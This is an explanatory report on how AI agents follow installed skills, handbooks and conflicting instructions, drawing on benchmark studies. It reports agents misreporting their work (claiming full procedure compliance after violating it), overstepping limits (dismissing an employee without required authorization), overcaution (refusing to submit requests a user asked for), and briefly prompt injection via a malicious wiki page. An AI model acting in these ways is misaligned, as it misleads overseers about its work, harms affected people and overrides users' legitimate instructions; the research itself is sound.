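**The agent reports following the procedure when it hasn't.** Gemini 3.5 Flash then reported that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed trajectory ended with a similarly confident statement, often citing the sections the agent had violated.

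These statements needn't be attempts to deceive. Claude Opus 4.8 had been wrong about who posted the message, so it told the real controller that every large item had a documented approval. Gemini 3.5 Flash had no similar basis for its claim, since it never opened the file.

If an agent claims compliance in nearly every run it fails, the claim is almost useless as evidence of success. Suppose an agent passes 36% of its runs and claims full compliance in all of those and in 95% of the rest. Learning that it claimed compliance then raises the probability of a pass from 36% to about 37%. Someone checking whether the agent made a backup should therefore look for the backup and its timestamp rather than rely on the agent's final report.

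### What the handbook results leave open

Panavas and colleagues conclude that agents treat the handbook as one more retrieved source and that its influence decays as the run goes on. The benchmark doesn't vary the distance between reading a rule and applying it, so it can't confirm the decay. The termination case fits this explanation badly, because the agent was still applying the rule when it searched for the authorization, and failed when it had to act on the result.

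The handbooks are also much longer than most skills. The shortest contains about 8,300 tokens and the median is 14,900, well above the recommended limit for the body of a SKILL.md file. The agent has to find and read them as PDF, Word or HTML files, without the loading system that a harness provides for skills. An agent might follow a six-step migration skill much more reliably.

All the runs used one harness, based on OpenHands, and compliance with skills can vary considerably between harnesses. The system prompt also told the agent not to ask the user for more information, and nobody was there to answer. A deployed agent might have asked its user first and avoided some of these failures, though the agent in these runs could still have reported the vice president's order to the HR director.

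The paper doesn't report a human baseline either, so a 36% pass rate doesn't show how far agents are from human performance. An employee given a 50-page handbook and a cluttered inbox would probably also miss one of 13 requirements fairly often. An employee would probably be less likely than an agent to dismiss someone after searching for a mandatory authorization and finding none, but both of these are guesses without human data.

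Agents can also err by following a policy too closely. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on healthcare administration with a skill that contains 1,290 documents, including operating handbooks and a medical library. The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.5 after removing parts of the skill. In utilization management, which reviews whether care meets an insurer's rules, removing the relevant handbook cut the pass rate from 32.0% to 17.3%. In prior authorization, where the agent prepares a request for the insurer's approval, it did slightly better with both the handbook and the medical library removed than with only one removed. According to the researchers, an agent that still had one of them checked everything exhaustively and refused to submit the request when uncertain.

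The benchmark counts those refusals as failures. A hospital that installed the handbook to prevent unjustified requests might welcome some of them, but a person who asked the agent to submit the request would find that the skill had overridden her instruction.

### A skill against the system prompt

Suppose the system prompt forbids changes to live databases during office hours. At noon, a user asks for a new column, and the third step of the migration skill is to apply the change to the live database. Both developers rank the company's rule above the user's request and any skill the user installed, so the agent should prepare the migration, perhaps complete the dry run, and wait until office hours end to apply it.

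The answer is less clear if the company wrote both the rule and the skill. The system prompt may tell the agent to follow installed skills for all database work, which would give the skill the same authority as the rule about office hours. The agent must then decide whether the company meant the rule to limit the skill or the skill to be an exception to the rule. In this case the agent can follow both by waiting, because the rule limits when it acts and the skill covers only how. If the rule and the skill required different backup tools, the agent could not follow both.

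There is little direct evidence about this kind of conflict. OpenAI has built a set of 596 prompts to test whether models follow 225 clauses of its Model Spec, including the requirement to follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher authority. Each prompt is a short conversation that targets one clause, with messages from the system, developer, user, assistant or tools. A good score would show that a model can apply this requirement when the conflict is obvious. It would be weaker evidence of how the model handles a system-prompt rule that conflicts with the fourth step of a skill, forty commands into a session.

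*Governance Decay*, the compaction study described earlier, supports this caution. Its models obeyed the rule whenever it was fully visible, but their context was shorter than any of the handbooks. The handbooks' rules also depend on one another across sections, and the studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found improved resistance to direct prompt injection, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. But a skill normally reaches the model through a file or a tool rather than in a user's message, and the agent has a legitimate reason to follow it, so the model can't resolve a conflict by distrusting the skill entirely.

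*HANDBOOK.md* includes a more realistic test of a stated priority, although the priority comes from the user. In a task about scheduling exit interviews, the user asks the agent to follow a section of the HR handbook, but to prefer an email from the handbook's author wherever the two conflict. She also forbids any interviews today or tomorrow. The agent has to combine the handbook, the email, the departing employees' replies, the issue tracker and the free slots in the calendar. Following the handbook alone produces the wrong schedule. The paper reports no separate pass rate for this task, and a failure could come from misreading the calendar as easily as from misapplying the priority.

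A cleaner experiment would keep the skill and the task the same and vary only the system prompt. One group of agents would get no added rule, a second would get a rule that contradicts a step in the skill, and a third would get the same rule with a statement that it outranks all skills. Comparing how often each group carries out that step would show how much the rule changes what agents do and how much the explicit ranking adds.

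### A skill against the model's training

Models are often trained to take the same actions that a careful skill prescribes. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to reduce the risk of irreversible actions by backing up the current state, doing a successful dry run, and documenting what they did. These closely resemble three of the six steps in the migration skill. If the training works as OpenAI intends, an agent may take these steps without opening the skill file, and a reader will credit the skill for behavior that came from training.

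A skill and the model's training differ in the details. The migration skill prescribes scripts/backup.sh and an entry in CHANGES.md, while training gives the model no reason to prefer that script or that file. The compliance scores of Han and colleagues provide indirect evidence about which one agents follow. Agents that opened a skill met about 60% of the requirements that a strong model was unlikely to meet unprompted, so they often followed the skill over their usual way of working. The unmet 40% doesn't measure the strength of habit, because agents also miss requirements when they forget them, misunderstand them or run out of turns.

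*HANDBOOK.md* also varies its handbooks' rules to catch agents that rely on assumptions instead of the text. One version may accept lab results for six months and another for twelve, so an agent that assumes the usual limit will sometimes be wrong. The researchers didn't compare each model's results on ordinary and unusual versions of the same rule, so the pass rates don't show how often a model followed an assumption instead of the handbook.

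To measure a disposition, researchers could write two versions of the migration skill that differ only in the backup tool. One would prescribe the tool that the model usually picks without a skill, and the other an equally good tool that it rarely picks. If agents used the prescribed tool in 95% of runs with the first version and 70% with the second, the 25-point gap would be an estimate of the disposition's effect. Agents should forget both versions about equally often, but an agent that forgets the first will often use the prescribed tool anyway. Some of the gap would therefore come from forgetting, and researchers would have to check whether the instruction was still in the agent's context.

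Anthropic wants Claude to follow many unusual instructions even when they come without a reason. Its example is an airline whose system prompt forbids discussion of the current weather. Claude should assume, as a new employee would, that the airline has a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to be predicting delays. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. By this standard, an agent should accept a company skill that requires every table name to begin with "zz_", but should question one that tells it to switch off the database's access controls before a migration.

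Training should prevail in the second case. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user delegates authority to a company wiki page that includes directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should point out the suspicious directions and ask the user to confirm before changing anything. The same defenses matter for skills written or altered to cause harm.

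These protections make the skill file a less complete guide to the agent's behavior. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment in Claude over giving it strict rules, because rules can't cover every situation, and it openly accepts that this makes Claude somewhat less predictable. A model trained this way will sometimes depart from a skill because a step seems pointless or harmful in the circumstances. If its judgment is good, the departures will improve the result, but predictions based on the skill's text will still be wrong.

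Training also fills the gaps that a skill leaves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain of command also covers underspecified instructions, particularly for agents, which should fill in the details themselves while controlling side effects. The migration skill has no instruction for a backup that takes six hours. Whether the agent waits, cancels or asks the user will depend mostly on its training.

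### Which should win?

The argument for following the skill over the user is that it makes the agent more predictable. A company installs the migration skill so that every migration has a backup, whoever requests it and however rushed they are. People in a hurry are the most likely to waive a precaution, and they are not always the ones who suffer if the data is lost. If any user can cancel step 1 with a sentence, the company's auditors learn little about what the agent will do from reading the skill file. Anthropic's arguments for rules also apply here, namely that rules make behavior more predictable and violations easier to identify, and that they are most useful when errors do serious damage.

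The user, however, knows things that the skill's author could not. The author wrote the backup step for production databases and never considered a table of invented customers that the user can regenerate in a minute. OpenAI lists users' freedom among its general principles. Anthropic wants Claude to voice its concerns but respect a user's decisions about matters within her purview. If she installed the skill herself, insisting on the backup would mean putting her earlier preference above her current one.

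Whether the skill or the user should prevail depends on who installed the skill and whose data is at risk. A user should be able to suspend her own skill on her own data with a clear instruction, but giving the instructions shouldn't be enough to let her suspend a company's safeguard for its customers' data. When the agent can't tell which situation it is in, asking her is a small inconvenience compared with losing a database. OpenAI recommends confirmation before potentially costly actions when instructions seem to conflict with what the user wants.

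Skill authors could make the agent's choice easier by writing down who may waive a step. The required name and description in a SKILL.md file don't record this, but an author can add a line to the body, such as "Only the database administrator may skip the backup." But the handbook in the termination case contained such a rule, and GPT-5.5 searched for the authorization it required, didn't find it, and ended the employee's job anyway.

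## What happens when two installed skills disagree?

Suppose a developer installs a second skill, schema-change, from another team, next to the migration skill. Both cover adding columns to tables. The steps in schema-change include writing a review note and committing the change to git, but not making a backup. Someone who reads either file might predict fairly well what an agent would do with that skill alone. With both installed, the agent may open only one, or open both and follow one, and neither file mentions the other.

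Installed skills commonly overlap. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, used snapshots of 20,947 public code repositories to work out which skills Claude Code would load together. They estimate that 23.5% of installed skills do the same job as another skill loaded with them. In projects that had copied a whole skill collection, the share was 37%. Shared names are weaker evidence of overlap. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, cite a count in which 46.3% of one marketplace's listings shared a name with another listing, but they caution that skills with the same name may contain different procedures.

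Skills for different jobs can also interact. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) points out that an agent can use the capabilities of every installed skill in one session. A skill that reads passwords and a skill that sends files over the network may each look harmless when read separately.

### When the agent opens the other skill

When a model in Claude Code chooses between two similar skills, it sees at most 1,536 characters of description for each, but the requirements that distinguish them are usually in the skills' bodies. The earlier experiments on similar descriptions counted wrong choices but didn't measure which of the intended skill's requirements went unmet as a result.

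To measure this, Yan and colleagues had a model list each skill's "core functions" before any run. These are requirements that a competent model would usually miss without the skill, that appear word for word in the file, and that someone can check in the output. A run's fidelity is the share of the first three applicable core functions that it fulfilled. A core function is exclusive if the competing skill doesn't require it, as the backup would be for the migration skill. Of all the core functions, 73% were exclusive.

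The researchers tested 312 pairs of real skills with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. Each request asked for what the installed skill does without naming it. Adding a similar skill lowered the share of runs that used the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. Fidelity fell by 2.6 points, and the share of exclusive core functions that agents fulfilled fell by 5.6. Task completion didn't fall (the estimate is a rise of 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 4.9), so a test that checked only results would have missed the problem.

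The loss of fidelity looks small compared with the loss of use, partly because the agents often worked without the installed skill anyway. They left it unused in 30.3% of runs even when it had no competitor. With only the similar skill available, they still fulfilled 46.3% of the installed skill's first three core functions, compared with 57.3% when they had the installed skill alone. Replacing the skill completely would have lowered fidelity by 11 points, or by 16.1 points on the exclusive core functions. Adding a competitor lowered it by roughly a quarter to a third as much.

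In one case, a project's skill called checkpoint instructed the agent to save a handoff note and not to change anything in git. The researchers added a similar skill called checkpoint-2. Haiku 4.5 used the new skill, saved the note and committed the work to git. Its final reply didn't name the skill it had used. Across 113 runs where the similar skill replaced the installed one, only one final reply (0.9%) named the skill used.

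Where a skill is located matters more than its position in the list. When the user's personal directory held a similar skill with the same name, Claude Code hid the project's version from the list, and its use fell by 35 points. The models still found and read the hidden files in 29.2% of these runs. When the competing skill came in a plugin, the agents used it in only 2.9% of runs. Reversing the order of the list changed use of the installed skill by only 0.6 points.

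The models in this experiment probably had more information than they would in ordinary use. The researchers raised Claude Code's default limit on the whole list because it would have removed at least one of the two descriptions from 95.8% of the lists shown to Opus 5. In a smaller check in Codex with OpenAI models, use dropped by a similar amount, 18.2 points.

Which skill the agent opens first has a large effect. Sometimes the same model, given the same pair, opened the similar skill first in one run and the installed skill first in another. Runs that opened the similar skill first fulfilled 9.4 points fewer of the exclusive core functions than runs that opened the installed skill first. Yan and colleagues also report that when agents opened the similar skill first, they failed to fulfill 37% of the exclusive core functions that agents had fulfilled with the installed skill alone. The 37%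 figure probably overstates the harm, because it starts from functions that succeeded in a single run, and some of those would fail if the same run were repeated.

In 97% of the runs that opened the similar skill first, the agent had not yet changed any file, so there was still time to intervene. The researchers tested a guard, a small program that blocks the first attempt to read the similar skill and tells the agent to use the installed one. The agent switched in 96% of cases. In cases where the agent tried to read the similar skill first both with and without the guard, the guard raised fidelity on the exclusive core functions by 17.8 points. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of first reads, because the researchers decided which runs had the guard. But someone must decide in advance which skill should take priority, and the user gets none of the blocked skill's requirements.

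### When the agent opens both

The guard would be unnecessary if an agent that read both files combined them. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, tested this by putting both skills in the system prompt, so that the model didn't have to choose which to open. Their benchmark, SkillClash, has 16 pairs of skills for writing things like commit messages, bug reports and database queries. Each skill has six rules and one worked example. Relative to the other skill in the pair, the six rules are:

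- one contradictory rule, which no output can satisfy together with its counterpart;
- one shared rule, which both skills contain;
- one entangled rule, which is compatible with its counterpart only if the model arranges the output carefully;
- three exclusive rules, which nothing in the other skill affects.

The researchers name one skill as the primary, and the output should follow that skill where the two contradict each other. A correct output then follows all six of the primary skill's rules and the other skill's entangled and exclusive rules, ten different rules in total. The benchmark includes a reference output that follows all ten, so a lower score can't be due to rules that are impossible to satisfy together.

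Seven models followed 93–99% of a skill's rules when it was the only one installed, but 61–62% of the rules when two conflicting skills were installed. Adding an unrelated skill made no difference, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. A model that followed both conflicting skills as well as possible would satisfy 11 of the 12 listed rules, or 92%. A model that followed one skill completely and only the shared rule from the other would satisfy 7, or 58%, which is much closer to the observed result.

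The individual outputs show the same thing. In 45–78% of them, the model followed all three exclusive rules of one skill and none of the other's, which the researchers call takeover. In one case, two skills for commit messages required different opening words. Qwen3-4B followed all of one skill's rules, including its opening, and left out the other skill's lines about the reason for the change, its risk and whether it broke anything, although it could have added all three.

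The worked examples cause most of these takeovers. Each one shows a finished output that follows only its own skill, and the model tends to copy that format. When the researchers removed the examples from both files, takeover fell to 7–41% of outputs. When they left an example in only one file, that skill won 67–93% of the takeovers for five of the six models tested. To guess which skill will win, it therefore helps to look for an example before comparing the rules. If both files have one, load order often decides the winner, but which position wins depends on the model. The skill loaded first won 77% of takeovers with GPT-4.1 and 3% with Phi-4-mini.

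The table compares several remedies. Its ranges cover all seven models, except that the researchers tested the shared example on six.

| What the model received | Achievable rules followed | Outputs with takeover | Outputs following all ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 58–60% | 45–78% | 0–2% |
| Both skills and a priority instruction | 62–71% | 36–82% | 0–9% |
| Both skills and an instruction to apply both | 69–89% | 0–46% | 2–22% |
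| Both skills, each ending with an example that follows both | 90–96% | 1–15% | 49–76% |
| One file merged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 96–99% | 0% | 68–94% |

The priority instruction named the skill that should win any conflict and told the model to follow all other rules of both skills. With this instruction, the model scored barely above the 60% it would get by following the primary skill alone, probably because a priority resolves only the contradiction, and most of the rules the model failed to follow didn't conflict with anything. Each skill also kept its original example, which showed an output that didn't apply the other skill's rules.

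The instruction to apply both skills worked better on the two larger models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B. It eliminated takeover, but only about a fifth of their outputs followed all ten rules, mainly because the models still failed to follow the entangled rules.

Using the skills one after the other didn't help either. When the models wrote a text with the primary skill and revised it with the other, they followed 53–67% of the achievable rules. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that two steps did help, with 88–100% accuracy compared with at most 7.6% in one step. But its main experiments use learned numerical prompts instead of written skills, and they test simple operations, such as shifting digits, where the second step builds on the first, whereas revising a text can delete what the first skill required.

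SkillClash probably exaggerates how badly a current agent would handle two real skills, because the researchers wrote its skills to conflict and most of the models it tested are small. When they reanalyzed the runs of Yan and colleagues, they found that agents using both skills met the installed skill's exclusive requirements about 8 points less often than agents using that skill alone. In SkillClash, the drop was 28 to 35 points, even on rules that could always hold. The comparison with real skills is less reliable, though, because the agents chose which files to open.

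### Turning two files into one

Claude Opus 5.5 produced the merged file in the table by listing the rules of both skills and identifying the pairs that interacted. It wrote a combined rule for each of those pairs, copied the other rules word for word, and added one example that followed both skills. Removing that example lowered the scores of four smaller models by 9 to 25 points, but those of the two larger models by only about 2.

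The quality of the merge depends on the model that writes it. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labeled all 48 interacting pairs of rules, while GPT-4.1 got 39 right and Phi-4-mini got 2. A team could therefore use a strong model once to write the file and then give that file to weaker models. Examples that broke a rule added little or nothing.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, describe a more elaborate method for public skills, whose rules nobody has sorted in advance. It represents each instruction as a constraint c = (τ, δ, σ), where τ is its type (format, behavior, tool, priority or style), δ is its text, and σ is the situation in which it applies. The method has four steps:

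1. A model extracts the constraints from each skill's text and scripts and records where each came from.
2. The system selects pairs of constraints that might interact. These have the same type and overlapping situations, or were hard to classify, apply everywhere, or have similar wording.
3. A model labels each pair as a hard conflict, a soft conflict, redundant or compatible. If its confidence is below 0.65, a second call reexamines the label.
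4. For a hard conflict, a model writes a condition or a priority. For a soft conflict, it writes one instruction that respects both constraints, and a further check looks for violations. For a redundant pair, it keeps the more complete version.

For example, one spreadsheet skill recommends the openpyxl library for editing formulas, while another requires Python's standard library for auditing workbooks. A merged instruction can remove the apparent contradiction by assigning each library to its own task.

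Huang and colleagues tested the method on spreadsheet, web and software tasks, with five public skills for each. Agents using the merged skill had success rates 4.8, 4.0 and 3.8 points higher, respectively, than agents using a file that a model had merged, criticized and revised without these steps. In a separate test with four synthetic skills for short programming problems, the researchers increased the total number of constraints from 20 to 140. Success fell from 70.6% to 27.9% with the unmerged skills, but only from 82.5% to 70.8% with the merged one.

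The gains of about four points are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest, because each method produced one file per set of skills and the intervals cover only repeated runs with that file. A second compilation might have produced a better or worse file. The synthetic skills also came from a pool with deliberately opposed preferences, such as minimal code and extensive documentation.

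Direct contradictions were rare in the public skills. Among 9,488 possible pairs of constraints in the spreadsheet skills, the system found 3 hard conflicts, 190 soft ones and 10 redundancies. It found 3 hard conflicts in the web skills and 1 in the software skills. A reader who searches two files only for direct contradictions will therefore miss most of their conflicts.

### What a reader gains and loses

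An agent's behavior is easier to predict from one merged skill than from two that disagree. Someone reading the two migration skills has to guess whether the agent will make a backup, but a merged skill can require a backup before every change and the review note afterwards. SkillFusion's merged files were also 10–36% shorter than the skills they replaced.

But merging loses some instructions. The merged files kept or covered 147 of 160 constraints from the spreadsheet skills, 74 of 78 from the web skills and 103 of 108 from the software skills. The simpler merge preserved only three or four fewer in each set. If the backup instruction is among those lost, a person who reads only the merged file can't tell.

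In a human audit of 300 pairs of constraints, the system found 50 of the 60 incompatible pairs and mistakenly flagged 9 compatible ones. A missed conflict leaves two incompatible instructions in one file, where they read as if one author had written both.

Readers of the merged file also can't distinguish a compromise from a rule that a team chose deliberately, because the prompt for resolving soft conflicts instructs the model not to mention conflicts in the new instruction. SkillFusion keeps a separate record that links every original constraint to its replacement. A reader can use it to find out who required the backup and what happened to that requirement, but the agent's instructions don't include the record.

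A merged file can also become outdated. If the database team adds a step to its migration skill, the merged file won't include it until someone recompiles the skills. Teams can avoid this by not installing overlapping skills. *Skill-Composer* (2026) proposes a system that breaks a user's request into requirements and selects skills to cover them, discarding those whose capabilities overlap. The reader can then consult the original files, but the agent loses any useful rule that appeared only in a discarded skill.

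## Are code skills a better guide to behavior than written ones?

Merging two skills can remove the contradictions between them, but a model still has to interpret the merged file. A code skill leaves less to interpretation because its procedure is a program that a computer executes. Anyone who can read the program can work out which commands it will run. Code is therefore a better guide than prose to what happens inside the program, but only a slightly better guide to the rest of what the agent does.

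### The same backup in prose and in code

A written version of the backup step might read, "Before changing anything, back up the database and check that the backup isn't empty." Here is a version in Python, for a database that runs on PostgreSQL:

```python
import os, subprocess

def back_up(database, folder):
    """Save a copy of the database and return the name of the file."""
    path = f"{folder}/{database}.dump"
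    subprocess.run(["pg_dump", "--format=custom", "--file", path, database],
                   check=True)
    if os.path.getsize(path) == 0:
        raise RuntimeError("The backup is empty.")
    return path
```

The function runs pg_dump, PostgreSQL's backup tool, and stops with an error if the tool fails or the file is empty. Unlike the sentence, the code also shows that a second call with the same arguments overwrites the first backup. An agent that made that second call after a faulty migration would destroy the only good copy.

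| What the reader wants to know | Prose | Program |
|---|---|---|
| How does the backup work? | The agent chooses the tool, the file name and the check. | The source code fixes all of these. |
| Does the backup happen at all? | Only if the agent carries out the step. | Only if the agent calls the function. |
| Which database does the agent copy, and to where? | The agent decides. | The agent decides when it fills in the two arguments. |
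| What if pg_dump is missing or the disk is full? | The agent may find another way. | The function fails. |
| What happens next? | The agent may continue, even without a good backup. | The agent gets a file name or an error, and may continue in either case. |

The program helps much more with answering the question in the top row, but it helps little with most of the others. If the agent passes the name of the test database, the function will make an exact copy of the wrong data.

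Even the top row needs a qualification, because a program can react to what it finds. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 code skills for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels. The skills read the game's current state and adjust their moves as it changes, and they may stop early if the character loses health. Someone who reads the source code of the explore skill learns how it chooses a direction, but can't know its route without knowing the dungeon.

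*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares what software can check in different skill formats before a run. Software can't check a purely written skill at all. If a skill declares its tools in a structured format, software can check the names and types of their inputs. If the skill is a program, software can analyze its source, and if the author has added a contract, it can also check conditions that must hold before and after the program runs. No format lets software verify the prose instructions or the condition for activating the skill, so code doesn't solve the problem of agents failing to open the right skill.

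### Programs that agents write for themselves

Voyager, the Minecraft agent from 2023, wrote its own skills as JavaScript programs. For each task, a model wrote a program and used the game's feedback and any error messages to correct it. Voyager stored the programs that worked in a searchable database and called them in later tasks. Surveys differ on how it decided whether a program worked. Badhe and colleagues say that programs had to pass unit tests, which run code on fixed cases, while Jiang and colleagues list the agent's verification of its own success. Unit tests would give a reader more assurance, because an agent can be wrong about whether it succeeded.

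Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, describe a stricter procedure for agents that use websites. They call it Agent Skill Induction, and it has six steps:

1. The agent attempts a task with basic actions such as clicking and typing. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the system discards apparent failures.
2. The system removes actions that caused errors and shortens the agent's recorded reasoning.
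3. A model turns parts of the attempt into functions. In one example, the agent had clicked "Marketing" and "All Reviews", searched the reviews for the word "satisfied", and reported the answer, 2. The model wrote one function that opens the reviews and another that searches them.
4. The model rewrites the trajectory so that calls to these functions replace the clicks, and deletes any basic actions after the last call. If the final message stayed in, the user would receive the correct answer even if both functions were broken.
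5. The system runs the rewritten trajectory on the website, and the agent finishes the task from there.
6. The functions join the agent's library if the model judges the task solved, the trajectory includes at least one new function, and every call had some effect on the website.

Step 4 relies on rewriting because Wang and colleagues found that agents given the same task again, with the new functions available, "may not always use new skills", since they have so many other possible actions. They don't report how often this happened. Still, the conditions were ideal for using a skill, because the function came from a successful attempt at the same task. A reader who finds a suitable function in the library therefore can't assume that the agent will call it.

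Passing the test shows that a function worked once, on one website, in the judgment of a model. This is much weaker than a proof, but most written skills come with less evidence. The test also filters out many programs. The system added programs after 15.6% of tasks, while a similar system that stored untested text added entries after 31.4%.

Programs also reduce the number of decisions the model has to make. In one test, a user who had moved asked the agent to change two addresses on a shopping website. An agent with no skills ran out of its 50 steps before finishing. The agent with written skills needed 27 steps, and the agent with code skills needed 4. As a rough guide, if each decision goes as expected 95% of the time, the compounding formula from earlier gives a 25% chance that all 27 go as expected and an 81% chance that all 4 do.

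### Two comparisons with opposite results

Direct comparisons of code and prose skills on the same tasks are hard to find. Wang and colleagues compared them using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. The agent solved 32.7% of the tasks without skills, 36.3% with text skills and 40.4% with code skills. The abstract reports relative gains for code of 23.5% over no skills and 11.3% over text, which are 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the gain over text of roughly −0.6 to 8.8 points, but the uncertainty may be smaller because both agents attempted the same tasks.

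The advantage over text may have more to do with testing than with code. Wang and colleagues examined this on the shopping website.

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Untested text | 32.6% |
| Tested programs that the agent can read but not call | 36.4% |
| Tested programs rewritten as text | 39.0% |
| Tested programs that the agent can call | 40.1% |

Of the 7.5-point improvement, 6.4 points remained after the researchers turned the tested programs back into text. Writing the procedure as a function may have helped too, since the untested text often contained redundant steps and details from a single task. The remaining 1.1 points are too few to show that callable code is better, because untested text scored 34.8% in the main results for the same website, which differs from its score in this table by more than the bottom two rows differ from each other.

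Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) found in *Break It Down, Pass It On* that text skills did better than code skills. They tested 11 models on three benchmarks, which covered office work, data science and everyday apps. The agents made skills from their own earlier work, using either whole tasks or subtasks depending on the condition. Each skill was either a written note or a Python function. The system retrieved skills and gave the agent their full text, and the agent could also call the functions by name.

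| Source of the skills | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

The differences behind these averages vary widely between models. With skills made from whole tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 17.0% with text and 1.0% with code on one benchmark, and 29.3% with text and 5.0% with code on another. This model alone accounts for nearly half of the 2.9-point gap in the top row. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, scored about 2 points higher with code than with text when the skills came from subtasks. Averages over mostly weaker models may therefore be a poor guide to the best current agents.

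The opposite results could come from differences in testing. Feng and colleagues removed functions that failed to load, but they don't describe any trial run like the one in Agent Skill Induction. A function can load without errors and still do the wrong thing. An agent may notice the same mistake in a written note and work around it, whereas a function carries it out. This explanation fits the results of Wang and colleagues on the shopping website, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so it remains a guess.

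Feng and colleagues have another explanation, which relies on a score that anyone can calculate before a run:

utility = specificity × abstractness

A skill rates high on specificity if it closely resembles at least one real task, and high on abstractness if it is about equally relevant to many tasks. The utility score measures resemblance by comparing numerical representations of the texts' meaning. Text skills had higher utility scores than code skills on all three benchmarks, and agents did better with the higher-scoring half of a library than with the lower-scoring half. But a Python function may score lower partly because it looks less like a task instruction.

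Both studies measured success, so neither shows which kind of skill is a better guide to behavior. Researchers could test this by giving people the code and written versions of a skill, asking them to predict specific actions, and checking the predictions against the trajectories.

### When the environment changes

Code skills have the disadvantage that they break when their surroundings change. If the company moves its data from PostgreSQL to a different database system, the sentence about making a backup still applies, but the Python function no longer works. Badhe and colleagues warn that programs made only from successful attempts tend to fail when something unexpected happens, because they don't include lessons from failures.

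Wang and colleagues tested their agents' skills by moving the agents from simulated websites to real ones. Some functions no longer matched the websites. For example, one sorted products by choosing an option from a drop-down menu, but the retailer Target's website opens a sidebar instead. The agents often recognized such mismatches and rarely called the outdated functions. On ten tasks for each kind of website, agents with code skills did better than those with text skills on shopping (90% against 80%) and forums (76.7% against 56.7%), and slightly worse on maps (93.3% against 100%). Ten tasks are too few for firm conclusions, but the outdated functions don't seem to have hurt performance much, probably because the agents could still click and type. However, the library became a worse guide to behavior because it contained functions that the agents rarely used.

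The NetHack experiment shows how much this kind of fallback hurts performance. Cupiał and colleagues ran 14 models with basic game commands only, with code skills only, and with both.

| Available actions | Estimated progress through the game | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Basic commands | 0.69% | $4.35 |
| Code skills | 1.98% | $0.59 |
| Both | 1.88% | $1.36 |

Code skills nearly tripled progress. They also cut costs, because one call to a skill can carry out many moves without querying the model. Giving the agent the basic commands as well preserved 95% of that progress but more than doubled the cost. The agent with both generally coped better when the researchers removed groups of related skills from the library.

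In one game, GPT-5 entered a vault where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, a situation no skill covered. After several useless calls, the agent dropped the gold with a basic command, walked out and resumed using the explore skill. In another game, the skill for fighting at a distance returned without doing anything, so the agent threw a javelin itself.

These repairs are sensible, but a reader of the 78 skills could not have predicted them in any detail. An agent limited to code skills can act only through programs that someone can inspect in advance. Once it also has basic commands, it can do anything the game allows, and it is most likely to use them in unusual situations, when a prediction would be most useful. Similarly, the backup function's source code doesn't show what the agent will do if pg_dump is missing. It may write its own backup command, ask the user for help, or apply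 the migration without a backup.

The experiment didn't include written skills, so it doesn't show whether an agent using them would have handled the vault better. Written skills do have one advantage for prediction, which is that the vague expectations they create are easier to meet. Someone who reads "Back up the database" expects only some kind of backup, which an agent can make in many environments, whereas someone who reads the function expects one file in one folder and will be completely wrong if the tool is missing.

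Many readers also can't check a program. A manager can read the six steps of the migration skill in a minute, but may not notice that the Python function overwrites old backups. Such a reader relies on the line of English at the top of the function, so they are still predicting behavior from prose.

### What a proof could guarantee

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, May 2026) proposes a way for software to prove that a skill stays within a declared list of capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. It handles the skill's scripts and the model's choices separately.

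For a script, an analyzer examines the source code and works out every effect that the script could have. No analyzer can find the exact set of effects for every possible program, but it can find a set that is certain to be large enough. It does this by tracing the program with summaries in place of real values, a technique called abstract interpretation. For example, the summary of a web address might be "any page under example.com". A rule for each kind of statement describes its effects, and the analyzer applies the rules to a loop repeatedly until the summary stops changing. When it can't tell what a statement will do, it assumes that every effect is possible. If E is the set of effects the script can really have, Ê the analyzer's estimate and D the declared list, the aim is to show that

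E ⊆ Ê ⊆ D

The left-hand relation holds if the analyzer is sound, meaning it never misses a possible effect. The analyzer then checks the right-hand relation. If both hold, the script can't have an effect outside the declared list on any input.

In Metere's example, a skill for summarizing web pages declares that it downloads pages from one domain and reads files from a cache folder. The analyzer finds that its script also writes to the folder, so the author must either declare that it does or change the script.

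The backup function would be more likely to fail the test because it starts a separate program, pg_dump. Metere's rules assume that a separate program can do anything unless the skill includes its source and the analyzer has checked it, so even a short, harmless function can fail.

This kind of analysis is possible because a programming language defines what each statement does. No such definition exists for the sentence "back up the database". What the model does after reading it depends on the model's weights, the rest of the context and the randomness in how it generates text. Metere therefore relies on the harness to check every tool call, rather than analyzing the prose. The harness refuses any call that needs an undeclared capability, regardless of what is written in the skill or why the model made the call. A further step searches possible sequences of calls, up to a fixed length,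 for one that changes something without a matching approval in the log.

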